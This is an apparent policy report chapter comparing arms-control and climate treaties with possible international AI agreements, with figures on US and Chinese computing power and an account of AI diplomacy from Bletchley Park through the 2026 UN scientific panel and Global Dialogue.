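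The suppliers closed most of this gap in 1992, after inspectors found that Iraq had hidden a weapons programme alongside the sites it had declared. Any country not recognised as a nuclear-weapon state now had to accept inspections of all its nuclear material before it could buy from them. This rule made the open treaty more attractive by removing an advantage of staying out, much as the ozone trade rules had done.

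The same rule can also be read unfavourably. IDSA's *The Non-Proliferation Orthodoxies Stalling India's NSG Bid* (2016), an Indian account, says the 1992 guidelines cut India out of world nuclear trade entirely. *Pakistan, India and the NSG*, a Pakistani commentary in the Daily Times, reports that some NPT members regard the NSG as an illegitimate instrument of industrialised countries that want to keep valuable technology to themselves. These members had given up nuclear weapons in return for access to peaceful technology, and a group they had not elected then decided what they could buy.

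In 2008 the Nuclear Suppliers Group made an exception for India after the United States pressed for one. The exception let India buy nuclear technology without joining the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty or giving up its weapons. This gave countries that had followed the treaty's rules for decades good evidence that friendship with Washington mattered more than compliance.

The Nuclear Suppliers Group seems to have both strengthened the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT) and caused resentment. Resentment did not lead many countries to leave the treaty. Only North Korea has announced its withdrawal, and it had its own reasons. The supplier rules probably made bombs slower and more expensive to build, although Pakistan still built them using stolen centrifuge designs and parts bought from foreign companies. But the resentment may have made it harder to negotiate later improvements, including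 stronger inspections, which many developing countries still treat as another demand from rich countries.

### Which club resembles a chip coalition?

Nuclear technology and chips are similar in that a few countries make equipment that everyone else needs. But the Nuclear Suppliers Group included the Soviet Union, the main American rival, from the beginning. Both countries had nuclear weapons and wanted to stop others from getting them. A coalition that withholds chips from China is more like CoCom, the group through which the United States and its allies kept militarily useful technology from the Soviet bloc after 1949.

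CoCom ended in 1994, and Russia became a founding member of its wider successor, the Wassenaar Arrangement, in 1996, but this happened after the Soviet Union had collapsed. For more than 40 years CoCom remained a closed group, and Washington and Moscow reached their agreements in separate negotiations. If AI followed the same course, the coalition would not grow to include China while China and the United States were rivals, and any limits that bound both would have to be negotiated separately.

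Inspection is also harder for AI. Inspectors can weigh and seal the uranium or plutonium that a bomb requires, but anyone with access to a model's weights can copy them in a few hours. A data centre also looks much the same whether it is running hospital software or training a dangerous system. Supplier controls might still slow the spread of large data centres, but they would not recover a model after its release.

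### When others did not follow

The ozone and bribery cases are well known partly because treaties followed, so someone who looks only at them will conclude that acting first works. A fair test would take every case in which a large country adopted a costly safety rule alone and count how many of those rules became international, which is not possible with only the three fields covered here.

Examples of moves that others ignored are easy to find. In April 1977, President Carter stopped American companies from reprocessing used nuclear fuel, because the process separates plutonium that could be used in bombs. He hoped other countries would stop too, and the US government pressed some of them to do so. France, Britain and Japan carried on, and President Reagan lifted the American ban in 1981. In 2014, the US government paused funding for experiments that could make influenza and some other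 viruses more dangerous. When it ended the pause in 2017, no international limit had followed.

Carter's three moves are useful to compare because the same government made them within about a year. The CFCs in spray cans had cheap alternatives. Companies that stopped paying bribes lost some contracts but could still compete for others. But countries with little uranium of their own thought reprocessing would secure their energy supply, and the American example offered them no replacement. Many governments now think of advanced AI in the same way, so they will probably want more than an example before they limit it.

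## How can one large country's participation help a multilateral agreement?

When a large country joins an agreement, it brings its own activity under the rules and can make joining safer or less burdensome for everyone else. This can do more than setting an example, as Carter did when he banned reprocessing. Other governments ignored his ban, even though it came from the most powerful country in the world.

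### What a large member adds

A large country's participation most directly increases an agreement's coverage. If most of the regulated activity takes place in that country, its joining brings most of that activity under the rules, whatever other governments do. This helps only if the country changes its behaviour, so a treaty that requires only what the country was already doing adds little safety.

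A large member can also reassure countries that would act only if others did. *Tipping Climate Negotiations* (Heal and Kunreuther, 2011) explains why a climate treaty might work this way. A country that makes its factories use cleaner energy may lose business to countries that do not, so each competitor that joins lowers the cost of joining for the next. Members can also share the cost of developing new technology. In Barrett's model, by contrast, a country loses the same amount by joining no matter how many others have already joined.

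AI is probably closer to Heal and Kunreuther's account because of competition. *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (2025) quotes the legal scholar Angela Huyue Zhang, who argues that China's lenient AI rules may give its companies a short-term advantage over American and European ones. If that is why Beijing keeps its rules lenient, stricter American rules would only increase the advantage, but a joint agreement could remove it.

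The third contribution is money, expertise and enforcement. Heal and Kunreuther's best example is unleaded petrol. Switching to it required finding a substitute for lead, redesigning car engines and converting refineries. The United States moved first and solved the initial two problems. Japanese and European carmakers sold many cars there, so they had to build suitable engines too, which left other countries with only their refineries to convert. American companies and testers could similarly develop safety tests, or ways to check what a chip is computing, that other countries could adopt cheaply. A large market also makes threats against outsiders more believable. Heal and Kunreuther think exporters would take a carbon tariff seriously if it came from China and the European Union together, or from a group that included the United States.

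Finally, a country with strict rules at home has a reason to want the same rules abroad, as American companies did with ozone-depleting chemicals and bribery. Its government has already been through the political fight over those rules, so joining a treaty would require little more of it. In AI, mandatory tests would create a stronger reason to want matching rules abroad than voluntary tests would, because a company that found voluntary tests too expensive could stop running them.

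### How one country can start a cascade

Suppose four countries account for all of a dangerous activity. A has 60% of it, B 15%, C 15% and D 10%. B will join an agreement once it covers 50% of the activity, C once it covers 60% and D once it covers 80%, so none of these three will join first. If A joins, coverage reaches 60%, which is enough for both B and C. Once they join, coverage rises to 90%, and D joins too.

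If B refuses to join no matter who else does, only C follows A. Coverage then stops at 75%, and D stays out because it wanted 80%. B has 15% of the activity, but its refusal keeps 25% outside the rules. The other members could pay D to join at 75%, which would raise coverage to 85% and leave only B outside.

A can also destroy the agreement it started. If it leaves after all four have joined, the other three cover only 40%, less than any of them required.

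Heal and Kunreuther describe a similar game with ten countries. Country 1 gets 0.91 points by staying out, country 2 gets 1.82, and so on up to country 10, which gets 9.1. A country that joins gets one point for every other member. If country 10 joins, country 1 can get 1 point by joining instead of 0.91, so it joins. Country 2 can then get 2 instead of 1.82, and the others follow in order. Only country 10 can start this sequence. If it later leaves, country 9 would get 8 as a member and 8.19 outside, so it leaves too, and the rest follow in reverse order.

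Heal and Kunreuther treat full membership as stable, but with their numbers it is not quite stable, because country 10 gets 9 when everyone has joined and could get 9.1 by staying out. The others would have to pay it a little more than 0.1 to take part. A leading AI country could be in the same position, since it has the most to give up and the others cannot start without it.

### Is the United States enough?

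In AI, the United States has an even larger share than country A. The estimates below all come from Epoch AI but measure different things.

| What the estimate counts | United States | China |
|---|---|---|
| AI computing power added since 2022, by where the chips ended up | 72% | About 10% |
| AI computing power added in the first half of 2026 | 78% | Not reported |
| Performance of large AI computing clusters, May 2025 | About 75% | 15% |
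| Computing power of leading AI chips, by owner, end of 2025 | 71% for five companies alone | Just over 5%, without smuggled chips |

The figure for early 2026 comes from a Taiwanese news report, *美國獨佔全球AI算力逾七成 加速拉大與中國差距* (何, 2026). The report also puts China's share of the world's AI chips at about 18% by number, so China's average chip must be much weaker. The five companies in Epoch AI's count by owner are Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle. Their combined share was 63% in early 2024.

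An agreement without the United States could cover at most 28% of the computing power added since 2022, while one without China could cover about 90%. If other countries cared only about how much computing power an agreement covered, they would need the United States to join but not China.

The worst dangers, however, depend less on the total than on whether a country outside the agreement has enough computing power to build a dangerous system, and China probably does. ChinaTalk's *Remote Access Buys Six Months of AI Lead* estimates that Chinese companies rent about a fifth of their AI computing power abroad, or a third if one counts only clusters suitable for training the most advanced models. That third is equivalent to roughly 1.2 million Nvidia H100 chips, about as much as Anthropic, a leading American developer, was using at the end of 2025. China's total for such training would then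 be around 3.6 million. ChinaTalk warns that its numbers are illustrative, but even half that total would exceed what Anthropic was using.

The rented chips also make it harder to decide who has to sign. By ChinaTalk's count of Epoch AI's data, three data centre sites in Johor, Malaysia, hold about 94% of the foreign computing power at sites linked to Chinese tenants. If an agreement covered activity on members' territory, Malaysia would have to join and inspect those sites. If it covered companies wherever they operated, China would have to take responsibility for the Chinese tenants. The American rule of November 2026 may reduce the problem by making such rentals harder.

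China's share of computing power may grow, but probably not enough to change the overall balance. Europe 2031's *Compute Forecast* assumes that it will rise from 11% to about 15% by 2031. The forecast measures computing power by the electricity the chips use, which overstates the shares of countries with inefficient chips.

China could matter even more through its effect on the United States. An American government might refuse to limit its own companies unless China accepted the same limits. In the example, A would then have its own condition for joining, and A and B could each wait for the other. The United States alone is probably enough to make common tests worthwhile for most countries. A limit on dangerous development also needs China, because of its computing power and because the United States might not join without it.

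### Chemical weapons

The Chemical Weapons Convention bans the development, production, stockpiling and use of chemical weapons, and lets inspectors check compliance. Countries began signing it in January 1993, and it was to take effect 180 days after the 65th ratification. Hungary became the 65th country to ratify on October 31, 1996, according to Disarmament Diplomacy's *Chemical Weapons Convention to enter into force in April 1997* (1996). Neither the United States nor Russia, the only two countries that acknowledged having chemical weapons, had ratified it by then.

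The threshold depended on the number of countries, not the size of their arsenals, so the treaty was going to take effect whether or not the countries with the largest arsenals joined. This put pressure on the Senate, because if the United States had not ratified by then, it would have no seat on the first governing council, and the treaty's trade restrictions would eventually hurt American chemical companies. The US government also had little reason to keep the weapons. Congress had ordered the army in 1985 to destroy most of them, so American negotiators were asking other countries to do what US law already required at home.

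The Senate approved the Chemical Weapons Convention (CWC) by 74 votes to 26 on April 24, 1997, and President Clinton completed ratification the next day, four days before the treaty took effect. Leklem reports in *Senate Gives Advice and Consent; U.S. Becomes Original CWC Party* that twelve more countries, including China and South Korea, ratified before the deadline, bringing the number of original members to 87.

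US ratification may have prompted some of the others, but all twelve countries faced the same deadline, and some would surely have met it anyway. China is the best evidence of US influence. Its legislature had approved the treaty in December 1996, but the government did not complete ratification until April 25, the same day as the United States. Russia missed the deadline, citing the cost, and ratified on November 5, by which time the total had reached 104, according to *Statement on Russian Ratification of the Chemical Weapons Convention* (Clinton, 1997).

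The Senate also nearly prevented any cascade. Opponents had attached one condition barring the United States from joining until China, Iran, Iraq, Libya, North Korea and Syria had ratified, and another requiring it to wait for Russia. Senators removed both in separate votes. If China was waiting for the United States, the first condition would have left the two countries waiting for each other indefinitely.

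American money and power also helped after 1997. Russia had declared about 40,000 tonnes of chemical weapons, the world's largest stockpile. The Arms Control Association reported around 2000 that Russia had not begun destroying them, largely because it lacked the money. The United States and other countries helped pay for the work, and Russia announced in 2017 that it had finished. In 2013, after a sarin attack near Damascus, the United States threatened to bomb Syria, then agreed with Russia on a plan under which Syria joined the treaty and handed over its declared weapons. Neither Russia nor Syria fully complied. Syrian forces used chemical weapons again, and Western governments blamed Russia for nerve agent poisonings in 2018 and 2020.

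### Biological weapons

In November 1969 President Nixon gave up American biological weapons without asking any other country to do the same. His officials thought nuclear weapons made the country's working biological arsenal unnecessary. Britain had already proposed a treaty against biological weapons alone, and in 1971 the Soviet Union dropped its demand that chemical weapons be dealt with at the same time. The Biological Weapons Convention opened for signature in 1972 and took effect in 1975.

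Nixon's decision made the treaty easier to reach but did not make the Soviet Union comply. The treaty had no inspectors, and Soviet officials secretly expanded their programme, which employed tens of thousands of people at its height. The Russian government admitted to it only in 1992. Opponents of an American pause in AI worry about the same risk the United States took then, when it gave up its weapons before it could check on its main rival.

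Governments spent more than six years negotiating an inspection protocol. The United States rejected the draft in July 2001, arguing that inspections would not catch cheats and could expose the secrets of its drug companies and its research on defences, and the talks collapsed. Several other governments also objected, so American support might not have been enough to save the protocol. But the other countries did not adopt one without the United States, and the convention still has no inspectors.

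The United States had accepted intrusive inspections for chemical weapons four years earlier. A chemical weapons programme needs large stocks, while a laboratory that makes vaccines can use much the same equipment as one that makes biological weapons. AI resembles biology here, because data centres doing useful work look like those doing dangerous work, and developers also have secrets to protect.

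### Kyoto and Paris

In July 1997, five months before governments adopted the Kyoto Protocol on climate change, the US Senate voted 95 to 0 against any treaty that limited American emissions without limiting those of developing countries. Kyoto set no limits for China or India. President Clinton signed it but never sent it to the Senate, and President Bush rejected it in March 2001.

The Kyoto Protocol needed ratification by 55 countries, including industrialised countries that had produced at least 55% of that group's carbon dioxide emissions in 1990. The United States had produced about 36%, leaving 64% among the rest. Russia had produced about 17%, so the others could reach only 47% without it. Once the United States was out, every large country that remained could demand concessions. Russia, Japan and Canada won generous allowances for their forests in 2001, and Russia ratified in late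 2004, a few months after the European Union agreed to support its entry into the World Trade Organization. The treaty took effect in February 2005.

The European Union kept cutting its emissions and urging others to do the same, but the rest of the world did not follow. Heal and Kunreuther conclude from this that the EU alone cannot tip other countries into cutting theirs. European subsidies and new Chinese factories did make solar panels much cheaper, which lowered the cost of cutting emissions even for countries that rejected the treaty.

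The Paris Agreement began with the two largest emitters, when Presidents Obama and Xi announced their national targets together in Beijing in November 2014. The United States would cut its emissions 26% to 28% below their 2005 level by 2025, and China would stop its carbon dioxide emissions from growing by around 2030. The announcement weakened two common excuses, because American opponents could no longer say that China had promised nothing and other developing countries could no longer cite Chinese inaction. Governments adopted the agreement in December 2015.

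To take effect, the Paris Agreement also needed 55 countries and 55% of emissions, this time measured globally. The United States and China, which together accounted for about 38%, joined on the same day in September 2016. The agreement took effect two months later, less than a year after its adoption, while Kyoto had taken more than seven years. The comparison probably exaggerates the value of their participation, since Paris was also easier to join because it let each country choose its own target and had no penalty for missing it.

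President Trump announced in 2017 that the United States would leave the Paris Agreement, and the withdrawal took effect in November 2020. President Biden rejoined three months later. *Disapproval of Climate Policy Dismantlement* (2023) reports that many people feared other countries would follow the United States out, but none did. Trump announced a second withdrawal in January 2025, to take effect on January 27, 2026, according to The Japan Times (2025). In July 2025, China and the European Union jointly promised to strengthen their own targets, according to USC Dornsife.

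In the four-country example, A's departure destroys the agreement. The Paris Agreement survived because it requires so little of its members that nobody has much to gain by leaving. An agreement that made countries give up valuable AI models or open their data centres to inspectors would be much more vulnerable.

### Do people give up when other countries defect?

Governments may stay in a treaty while voters lose patience with its costs. Survey experiments, mostly on climate change, have tested this. Tingley and Tomz found in 26 countries that most people did not want their own country to do less in response to others doing too little.

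Beiser-McGrath and Bernauer ran a more detailed test in *Commitment-Failures Are Unlikely to Undermine Public Support for the Paris Agreement*, surveying about 3,000 people in China and 3,000 in the United States. Each person chose five times between two possible climate agreements, and some first saw figures on how much coal other countries were burning. News that Britain was burning more coal lowered the chance of accepting the most popular agreement by 12 percentage points, but it stayed above 75%. Chinese respondents hardly reacted to other countries' behaviour. Americans who learned that China was burning more coal became more eager to include China in the agreement.

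There are reasons to be cautious about these results. Cutting coal also cleans the local air, so people may want it whatever other countries do. Most Chinese respondents misread the graph of China's own coal use, although excluding those who failed such checks barely changed the findings.

Action by other countries does seem to increase public support for action at home. Bechtel, Scheve and van Lieshout (2022), in *Improving public support for climate action through multilateralism*, asked 6,000 people in France, Germany and Britain about a carbon tax. Support was 53% if their own country acted alone and 59% if other major economies acted too. The difference almost disappeared when respondents learned that the tax would prevent only a few of the harms of climate change. People apparently do not value joint action much if they think the policy will fail. Beiser-McGrath and Bernauer (2022),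 in *Domestic provision of global public goods*, similarly found that emissions cuts abroad increased support for further action at home, while emissions increases abroad did not necessarily reduce it.

This is fairly good news for a large country that wants others to follow, but the kind of pledge it makes seems to matter. *Conditionality and the Politics of Climate Change* describes experiments in ten large emitters in which only unconditional pledges made people in other countries want more ambitious policies. The conditional commitments that helped climate clubs grow in Hovi and colleagues' simulations might therefore appeal more to negotiators than to voters.

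When a large country leaves an agreement, most of the loss of public support may be at home. Good Authority's *When Trump withdraws from global agreements, will the public follow?* (2026) reports that Republican support for the Paris Agreement fell by 9.3 percentage points between surveys taken before and after the January 2025 announcement of US withdrawal. In Argentina, news of the US exit had no meaningful effect on support for the agreement, but the possibility of Argentina leaving lowered it.

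The evidence on AI is thinner. Swartz, in *Voters Prioritize AI Safety (Even If It Means Falling Behind China)*, reports an April 2026 poll of 2,702 American voters in which a majority preferred stricter AI rules even if the United States might lose its lead to China. An earlier poll by the same firm found that most voters also wanted to keep the lead, so their answers may depend on which aim the question puts first. *Governing Artificial Intelligence* (2026) reports a survey of people in seven countries. Respondents in Brazil, Germany, India, South Africa and Britain preferred international AI rules to national ones, but Chinese respondents preferred national rules and Americans had no clear preference. Support for international rules was therefore weakest in the two countries whose governments matter most for a limit, though neither survey measured how people would react if a rival broke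 an agreement.

### Landmines without the great powers

Countries can also reach an agreement without waiting for the largest powers. In October 1996 Canada's foreign minister, Lloyd Axworthy, invited governments to negotiate a ban on anti-personnel mines within about a year. The talks took place outside the UN's disarmament conference, where any member can block a decision. At the final meeting in Oslo in September 1997, the United States asked for an exception for Korea, another for mines packaged with anti-tank weapons, and a nine-year delay. The other governments refused, and the United States did not sign the treaty.

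In December 1997, 122 countries signed the Mine Ban Treaty, which took effect in March 1999. More than 160 eventually joined, but not the United States, Russia, China, India or Pakistan. Members destroyed over 50 million stored antipersonnel mines, and legal trade in such mines almost stopped. Recorded casualties fell from about 9,000 in 1999 to fewer than 4,000 in 2013. The treaty also influenced countries that rejected it. The United States, for example, stopped producing the mines and hardly used them for decades.

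The weakness became obvious after Russia invaded Ukraine in 2022 and laid mines on a huge scale. The United States, also outside the treaty, agreed to supply Ukraine with mines in 2024. In 2025 Estonia, Latvia, Lithuania, Finland and Poland, all of which border Russia, announced that they would leave the treaty, and their withdrawals took effect between December 2025 and February 2026. These governments kept their promise only until a hostile neighbour looked dangerous. Their decisions are probably a better guide to military AI than the climate surveys, because limits on military AI, like a ban on mines, could weaken a country's defences, whereas cutting coal use does not.

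An AI agreement modelled on the landmine treaty would also cover much less. More than a hundred countries had mines to give up, while an AI agreement that included neither the United States nor China would cover only about 18% of the computing power added since 2022. Such an agreement could still usefully regulate how governments use AI, for example by banning certain weapons, because many countries buy or deploy systems they cannot build. The Program for Public Consultation found in 2025 that majorities of both Republicans and Democrats favoured an international treaty to ban lethal autonomous weapons, so such a ban could appeal to American voters even if their government did not help to write it.

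### What a large member costs

Unlike negotiators in Oslo, who kept their terms and lost the United States, those in Paris softened the climate agreement to keep American support. The final draft said that developed countries "shall" set emission targets for their whole economies. American officials warned that a binding duty would have to go to the Senate, so negotiators changed the word to "should". This meant that no country had a legal duty to reach its target.

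The United States also weakened the chemical weapons treaty as it joined. The Senate attached 28 conditions to its approval, one of which barred inspectors from taking samples out of the country for analysis. A 1998 law let the president refuse an inspection on national security grounds. If other governments claimed the same right, they could turn inspectors away from the places they most needed to see. Leklem reports that, to get the treaty through the Senate, Clinton also agreed to merge the government's arms control agency into the State Department and promised to consider withdrawing if other members abused the treaty's rules on chemical trade.

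An AI agreement could face similar demands. The United States might accept tests for commercial models but exempt military ones, which would be a serious problem if the most dangerous systems were military. Or it might accept inspections only by its own officials, which might be tolerable if China could check the results in some other way.

When a treaty body depends on a large member, that member has influence over it after the treaty is in force. In 2002 the United States, which paid about a fifth of the chemical weapons inspectorate's budget, campaigned to remove its director, José Bustani. Most voting members supported his removal, which an international tribunal later ruled unlawful. An AI inspectorate that relied on American money, testers and access to models would find it hard to accuse an American company of cheating.

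A multilateral agreement would also suffer if the United States left. The US withdrawal from the World Health Organization (WHO) took effect in January 2026. The United States had been the WHO's largest donor, and members had already cut the WHO's planned budget for the next two years by about a fifth. The Green Climate Fund, which helps poorer countries deal with climate change, had lost US funding earlier. President Obama promised it $3 billion and delivered $1 billion before Trump cancelled the rest.

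An AI agreement could reduce this damage by spreading its staff and costs among several members and by requiring long notice before a country leaves. The Paris Agreement requires a year's notice, and AI developers might release several generations of models in that time. Money and inspectors are easier to replace than the computing power an agreement covers. If the United States left, the remaining members would have at most 28% of the computing power added since 2022, and more than a third of that would be in China.

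## What has US participation or refusal done to international AI forums?

Beginning in 2023, President Biden's administration helped set up several international forums on AI. President Trump's administration has opposed some, abandoned others and changed the purpose of the rest. Comparing the two periods gives some idea of how much American support matters to these forums, but the comparison is imperfect because several other governments were losing interest in AI safety before Trump returned to office in January 2025.

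These forums are also much weaker than the treaties on ozone or chemical weapons. They produce declarations, scientific reports and shared tests, but they cannot limit what a company builds.

### Bletchley and the first UN resolution

Britain hosted the first AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park in November 2023 and invited China over the objections of some British politicians. The United States and China both signed the Bletchley Declaration, along with 26 other countries and the European Union. The declaration warned that the most capable models could cause "serious, even catastrophic, harm", and it led to further summits and to the International AI Safety Report. But American support did not guarantee China's. Chinese officials attended the ministers' meeting in Seoul in May 2024 but did not sign its closing statement.

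The United States had more success at the UN. In March 2024 the General Assembly adopted an American resolution on safe, secure and trustworthy AI without a vote. *Liberal Democracies Are Retreating From AI Safety* (Kraus, 2025) describes it as the first major General Assembly resolution on AI. China was one of more than 120 co-sponsors, and in July the United States co-sponsored a Chinese resolution on helping poorer countries build AI skills and infrastructure. The American resolution left out military AI, which probably made agreement much easier.

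In September 2024, UN members adopted the Global Digital Compact, a non-binding agreement that promised a scientific panel and a global dialogue on AI. The Biden administration supported the compact and so helped create the two bodies that the Trump administration later opposed.

Even then, American participation involved concessions. Biden's negotiators signed an AI treaty drawn up by the Council of Europe, a human rights organisation separate from the European Union, but Kraus notes that they sought exemptions for private companies. The final text lets each government choose how to apply the treaty to the private sector, which is a large gap because companies build the technology.

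### The safety institute network

The network of AI safety institutes, whose founders left China out, first met in San Francisco in November 2024, with the United States as chair. The other members were Australia, Britain, Canada, France, Japan, Kenya, Singapore, South Korea and the European Union.

The network's main output has been shared testing. Before the first meeting, the American, British and Singaporean institutes tested the same Meta model and found signs that small differences in method could change the results, which matters if governments ever want to rely on each other's tests. In 2025 members tested AI agents together, with Singapore's institute leading the work on fraud and leaks of private data and Britain's leading the work on hacking. These exercises were small, and no company's model release depended on them.

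The Trump administration kept the United States in the network but dropped "Safety" from the name of its own AI Safety Institute, which the Commerce Department renamed the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) in June 2025. The network is now called the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, according to the German Marshall Fund's *Can the Transatlantic Community Align on AI Safety?*. Britain had already replaced "Safety" with "Security" in its own institute's name.

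The new names did reflect some change of purpose. Kraus notes that CAISI's duties now include guarding against "burdensome and unnecessary regulation" of American technology by foreign governments, so an institute set up partly to work with other regulators must also resist them. But CAISI has continued to test models. Tanner and colleagues report that in May 2026 it announced agreements to evaluate models from Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI before release, adding to earlier agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI. The German Marshall Fund advises Europeans to describe joint projects with Washington as work on catastrophic risk, cybersecurity or children, and to avoid the phrase "AI safety". This is probably good advice, since the administration seems to object more to the phrase than to the tests.

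Leaving China out did not isolate it from the other members. In September 2025, people from the Canadian, Chinese and Singaporean safety institutes spoke at AI Safety Connect, a New York event about possible "red lines" for AI. No American official spoke there, according to Axios' *The world pushes ahead on AI safety*.

### Paris and New Delhi

The Paris summit in February 2025 was the first after Trump's return to office. About 60 countries, including China and India, signed a statement on inclusive and sustainable AI, but the United States and Britain refused. Vice President JD Vance told the summit that the AI future would not be won "by hand-wringing about safety". The British government, by contrast, said the statement was not clear enough about global governance and did not deal properly with national security.

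The other countries signed despite the refusals, which do not adequately explain why the statement required so little. France had begun planning a summit about economic opportunity well before the American election. Kraus traces the change in French policy to 2023, when France joined Germany and Italy in opposing EU rules for general-purpose models, partly to protect the French AI company Mistral.

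The G7 is a better test of American influence, because its membership stayed the same while the US government changed. In 2023 the group adopted a code of conduct asking AI developers to test for biological threats and invest in cybersecurity. Ben Buchanan, who advised Biden on AI, said the code drew heavily on promises that companies had made to the White House. The G7's 2025 statement on AI does not contain the word "safety" or mention biological threats. At the 2026 summit in Évian, leaders discussed sharing information about AI incidents and agreed on measures to protect children, but Tanner and colleagues found no reference to the code or the process behind it in the leaders' texts. Kraus blames the change on industry lobbying and competition with China as well as Trump. Those pressures affected all seven countries, but the group produced its most detailed safety text when the US government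 wanted one.

The Trump administration did sign the declaration from the next summit, in New Delhi in February 2026, as did China. Daily Sabah's *Global summit urges ‘secure, trustworthy’ AI but offers no binding steps* (2026) counted 86 countries and two international organisations as signatories. The total later rose to 91, according to Vikaspedia's *New Delhi Declaration on AI Impact*.

The text was easy to accept. A February 10 draft, reproduced in the Council of the EU's *AI Impact Summit Declaration* (2026), uses "voluntary" ten times and never uses "risk". It "takes note" of several projects, such as a shared collection of testing tools, without committing anyone to fund or use them. *India's AI Impact Summit closes with the New Delhi Declaration* (Nolan, 2026) quotes Mark Brakel of the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns for AI safety, complaining that people had discussed loss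 of control and national security in the corridors but that neither reached the official outcome. It also reports that AI companies voluntarily promised to publish data on how people use their systems and to test those systems in more languages.

The US signature therefore brought the two leading AI powers back into one declaration, but it placed no obligations on either. India also wanted a summit about development and investment, so the United States does not deserve all the blame for the omission of risks. The United States made a more concrete gain in New Delhi when India joined Pax Silica, the US-led supply chain group, during the summit.

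### The UN goes ahead

In August 2025 the UN General Assembly set up its scientific panel and its Global Dialogue on AI Governance. Members endorsed the resolution unanimously, according to Briefly's *U.S. breaks with UN on global AI oversight*, which means the Trump administration did not oppose it. A month later Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, told the Security Council that the United States "totally" rejected efforts by international bodies to assert "centralized control" over AI.

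The clearest measure of support for that position is the recorded vote that the United States requested on February 12, 2026, on appointing the panel's 40 members. The General Assembly approved them by 117 votes to 2, and only Paraguay voted with the United States. Tunisia and Ukraine abstained, and the other 72 members did not vote. Ukraine's representative backed the panel but objected to an expert whom Russia had nominated, according to the United Nations' *General Assembly Appoints Artificial Intelligence Panel, Names Joint Inspection Unit Members*. WTOP's *UN approves 40-member scientific panel on the impact of artificial intelligence* (2026) reports that American allies in Europe and Asia voted in favour, as did Russia and China.

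The panel presented its first report in July. Tanner and colleagues highlight its finding that AI agents' capacity for software tasks doubles every four to seven months, while reliable ways of controlling them lag behind. The panel's co-chairs, Yoshua Bengio and the Philippine journalist Maria Ressa, recommended no policies because they thought doing so would politicise the evidence.

American opposition made little difference to this work because the panel reviews existing research and its members serve as individuals. Unlike an inspectorate, it did not need access to American models or data centres.

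The Global Dialogue first met in Geneva on July 6 and 7, 2026, and was the first international AI forum to bring together all 193 UN members. The United States had called both UN bodies a "significant overreach", but it sent a White House adviser, Katie Strickland, who spoke about AI adoption, economic growth and liberty. Tanner and colleagues describe this as working-level participation.

The Dialogue survived, but it is hard to call it strong. In a discussion that Tanner and colleagues organised later that month, some participants saw the Geneva meeting as the first real opportunity for developing countries to shape AI governance, while others found it abstract. A more enthusiastic American delegation might have made the discussion of frontier models more useful, because American companies and officials know the most about them, but it would not have changed the Dialogue's mandate, which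 does not include negotiating.

### Washington's reasons

The American position reflects a view about how to regulate AI as well as a dislike of the UN. In *Remarks by Director Michael Kratsios at the India AI Impact Summit*, Kratsios (2026) argued that AI rules should be local because they must suit the needs of particular people. He favoured separate rules for each sector and use. A medical regulator, for instance, already knows how to judge a device that reads scans, and a new world body would not.

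He also fears concentrated power, because a government that wanted to censor or spy on people would want control of a body that could decide which AI systems they may use. In the 2025 Security Council debate, the United States warned that heavy regulation encourages centralisation and increases the danger that someone will use AI for "tyranny and conquest", according to the United Nations' *‘Innovation Must Serve Humanity — Not Undermine It’, Cautions Secretary-General*. The administration's 2025 AI Action Plan, quoted in Nextgov's *US opposes global AI standards but sees value coordinating on ‘real-world harms’* (2026), also complains that Chinese companies have tried to shape international standards for facial recognition and surveillance.

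Kratsios thinks attention to "speculative risks" protects large companies from competition and keeps poorer countries from benefiting from AI. He offered those countries export financing and volunteers to help install American systems.

The worry about central control is reasonable for a body like the one Ryan proposes, which could block dangerous models anywhere. It is a much weaker objection to the panel or the Dialogue, because neither can regulate anyone. NBC News' *U.S. rejects international AI oversight at U.N. General Assembly* reports that Amandeep Gill, the UN secretary-general's envoy on technology, denied that they were "top-down power grabs" and said regulation would stay with national governments. The US could reply that institutions tend to acquire powers over time. In September 2026 Kratsios warned the Security Council that dialogue must not "drift towards global governance",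 according to the Turkish broadcaster A News.

National rules also do nothing about dangers that begin abroad, as Nonzero's *Trump’s Dangerous AI Nationalism* argues. The administration partly accepts this. According to Nextgov, Jacob Helberg, a senior State Department official, said in June 2026 that the administration was discussing whether to coordinate with other countries on cyberattacks, threats to infrastructure and deepfakes. It had not reached a decision.

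Some of the companies the policy is supposed to protect want more cooperation. Sam Altman of OpenAI and Dario Amodei of Anthropic spoke at the same Security Council meeting in September 2026 and urged governments to manage AI's risks together. *Trump calls AI oversight a 'globalist scheme'* (Roytburg, 2026) contrasts their visit with the president's speech to the General Assembly. Kratsios repeated Trump's phrase to the Council and applied it to "superintelligence", the administration's new name for all AI. He said there was no reason to pause development or constrain it with new global structures, because the United States had already worked with leading companies on testing and set up a clearing house for software vulnerabilities.

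### The American alternative

The administration prefers voluntary arrangements at home. An executive order of June 2026 allows AI companies to give the government up to 30 days' access to certain models before release, and expressly rules out compulsory licensing. On September 29, several companies and President Trump signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a set of voluntary commitments. Reuters reported in *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* (December 2026) that Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX had agreed to form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by December 31. Minimum standards for companies' internal controls are due by the end of January 2027.

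The White House Accord may do more for safety in the next few months than any of the international declarations, because the companies that signed it build many of the most powerful models. Other governments could also copy its auditors' methods. But the accord is voluntary, so companies can withdraw from it. Foreign governments have no part in checking it, and it does not cover Chinese developers.

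The government has not always relied on voluntary cooperation. In June 2026 the Commerce Department used export controls to make Anthropic withdraw its two most advanced models until July 1, according to Lawfare's *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (October 2026). The administration is apparently willing to restrain an American company when alarmed enough, but it objects most firmly to letting other governments share in the decision.

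### Military AI after the United States withdrew

The United States launched its Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy in The Hague in February 2023. Countries that endorsed it agreed that military AI should comply with international law and operate within a responsible human chain of command. By November 2023, 47 countries had endorsed it, according to Vergun's *U.S. Endorses Responsible AI Measures for Global Militaries*. They included Britain, Japan and Singapore, but also Libya, as CNAS's *The Next Step in Military AI Multilateralism* (2024) points out, so the group extended beyond the usual American allies. China and Russia did not endorse it.

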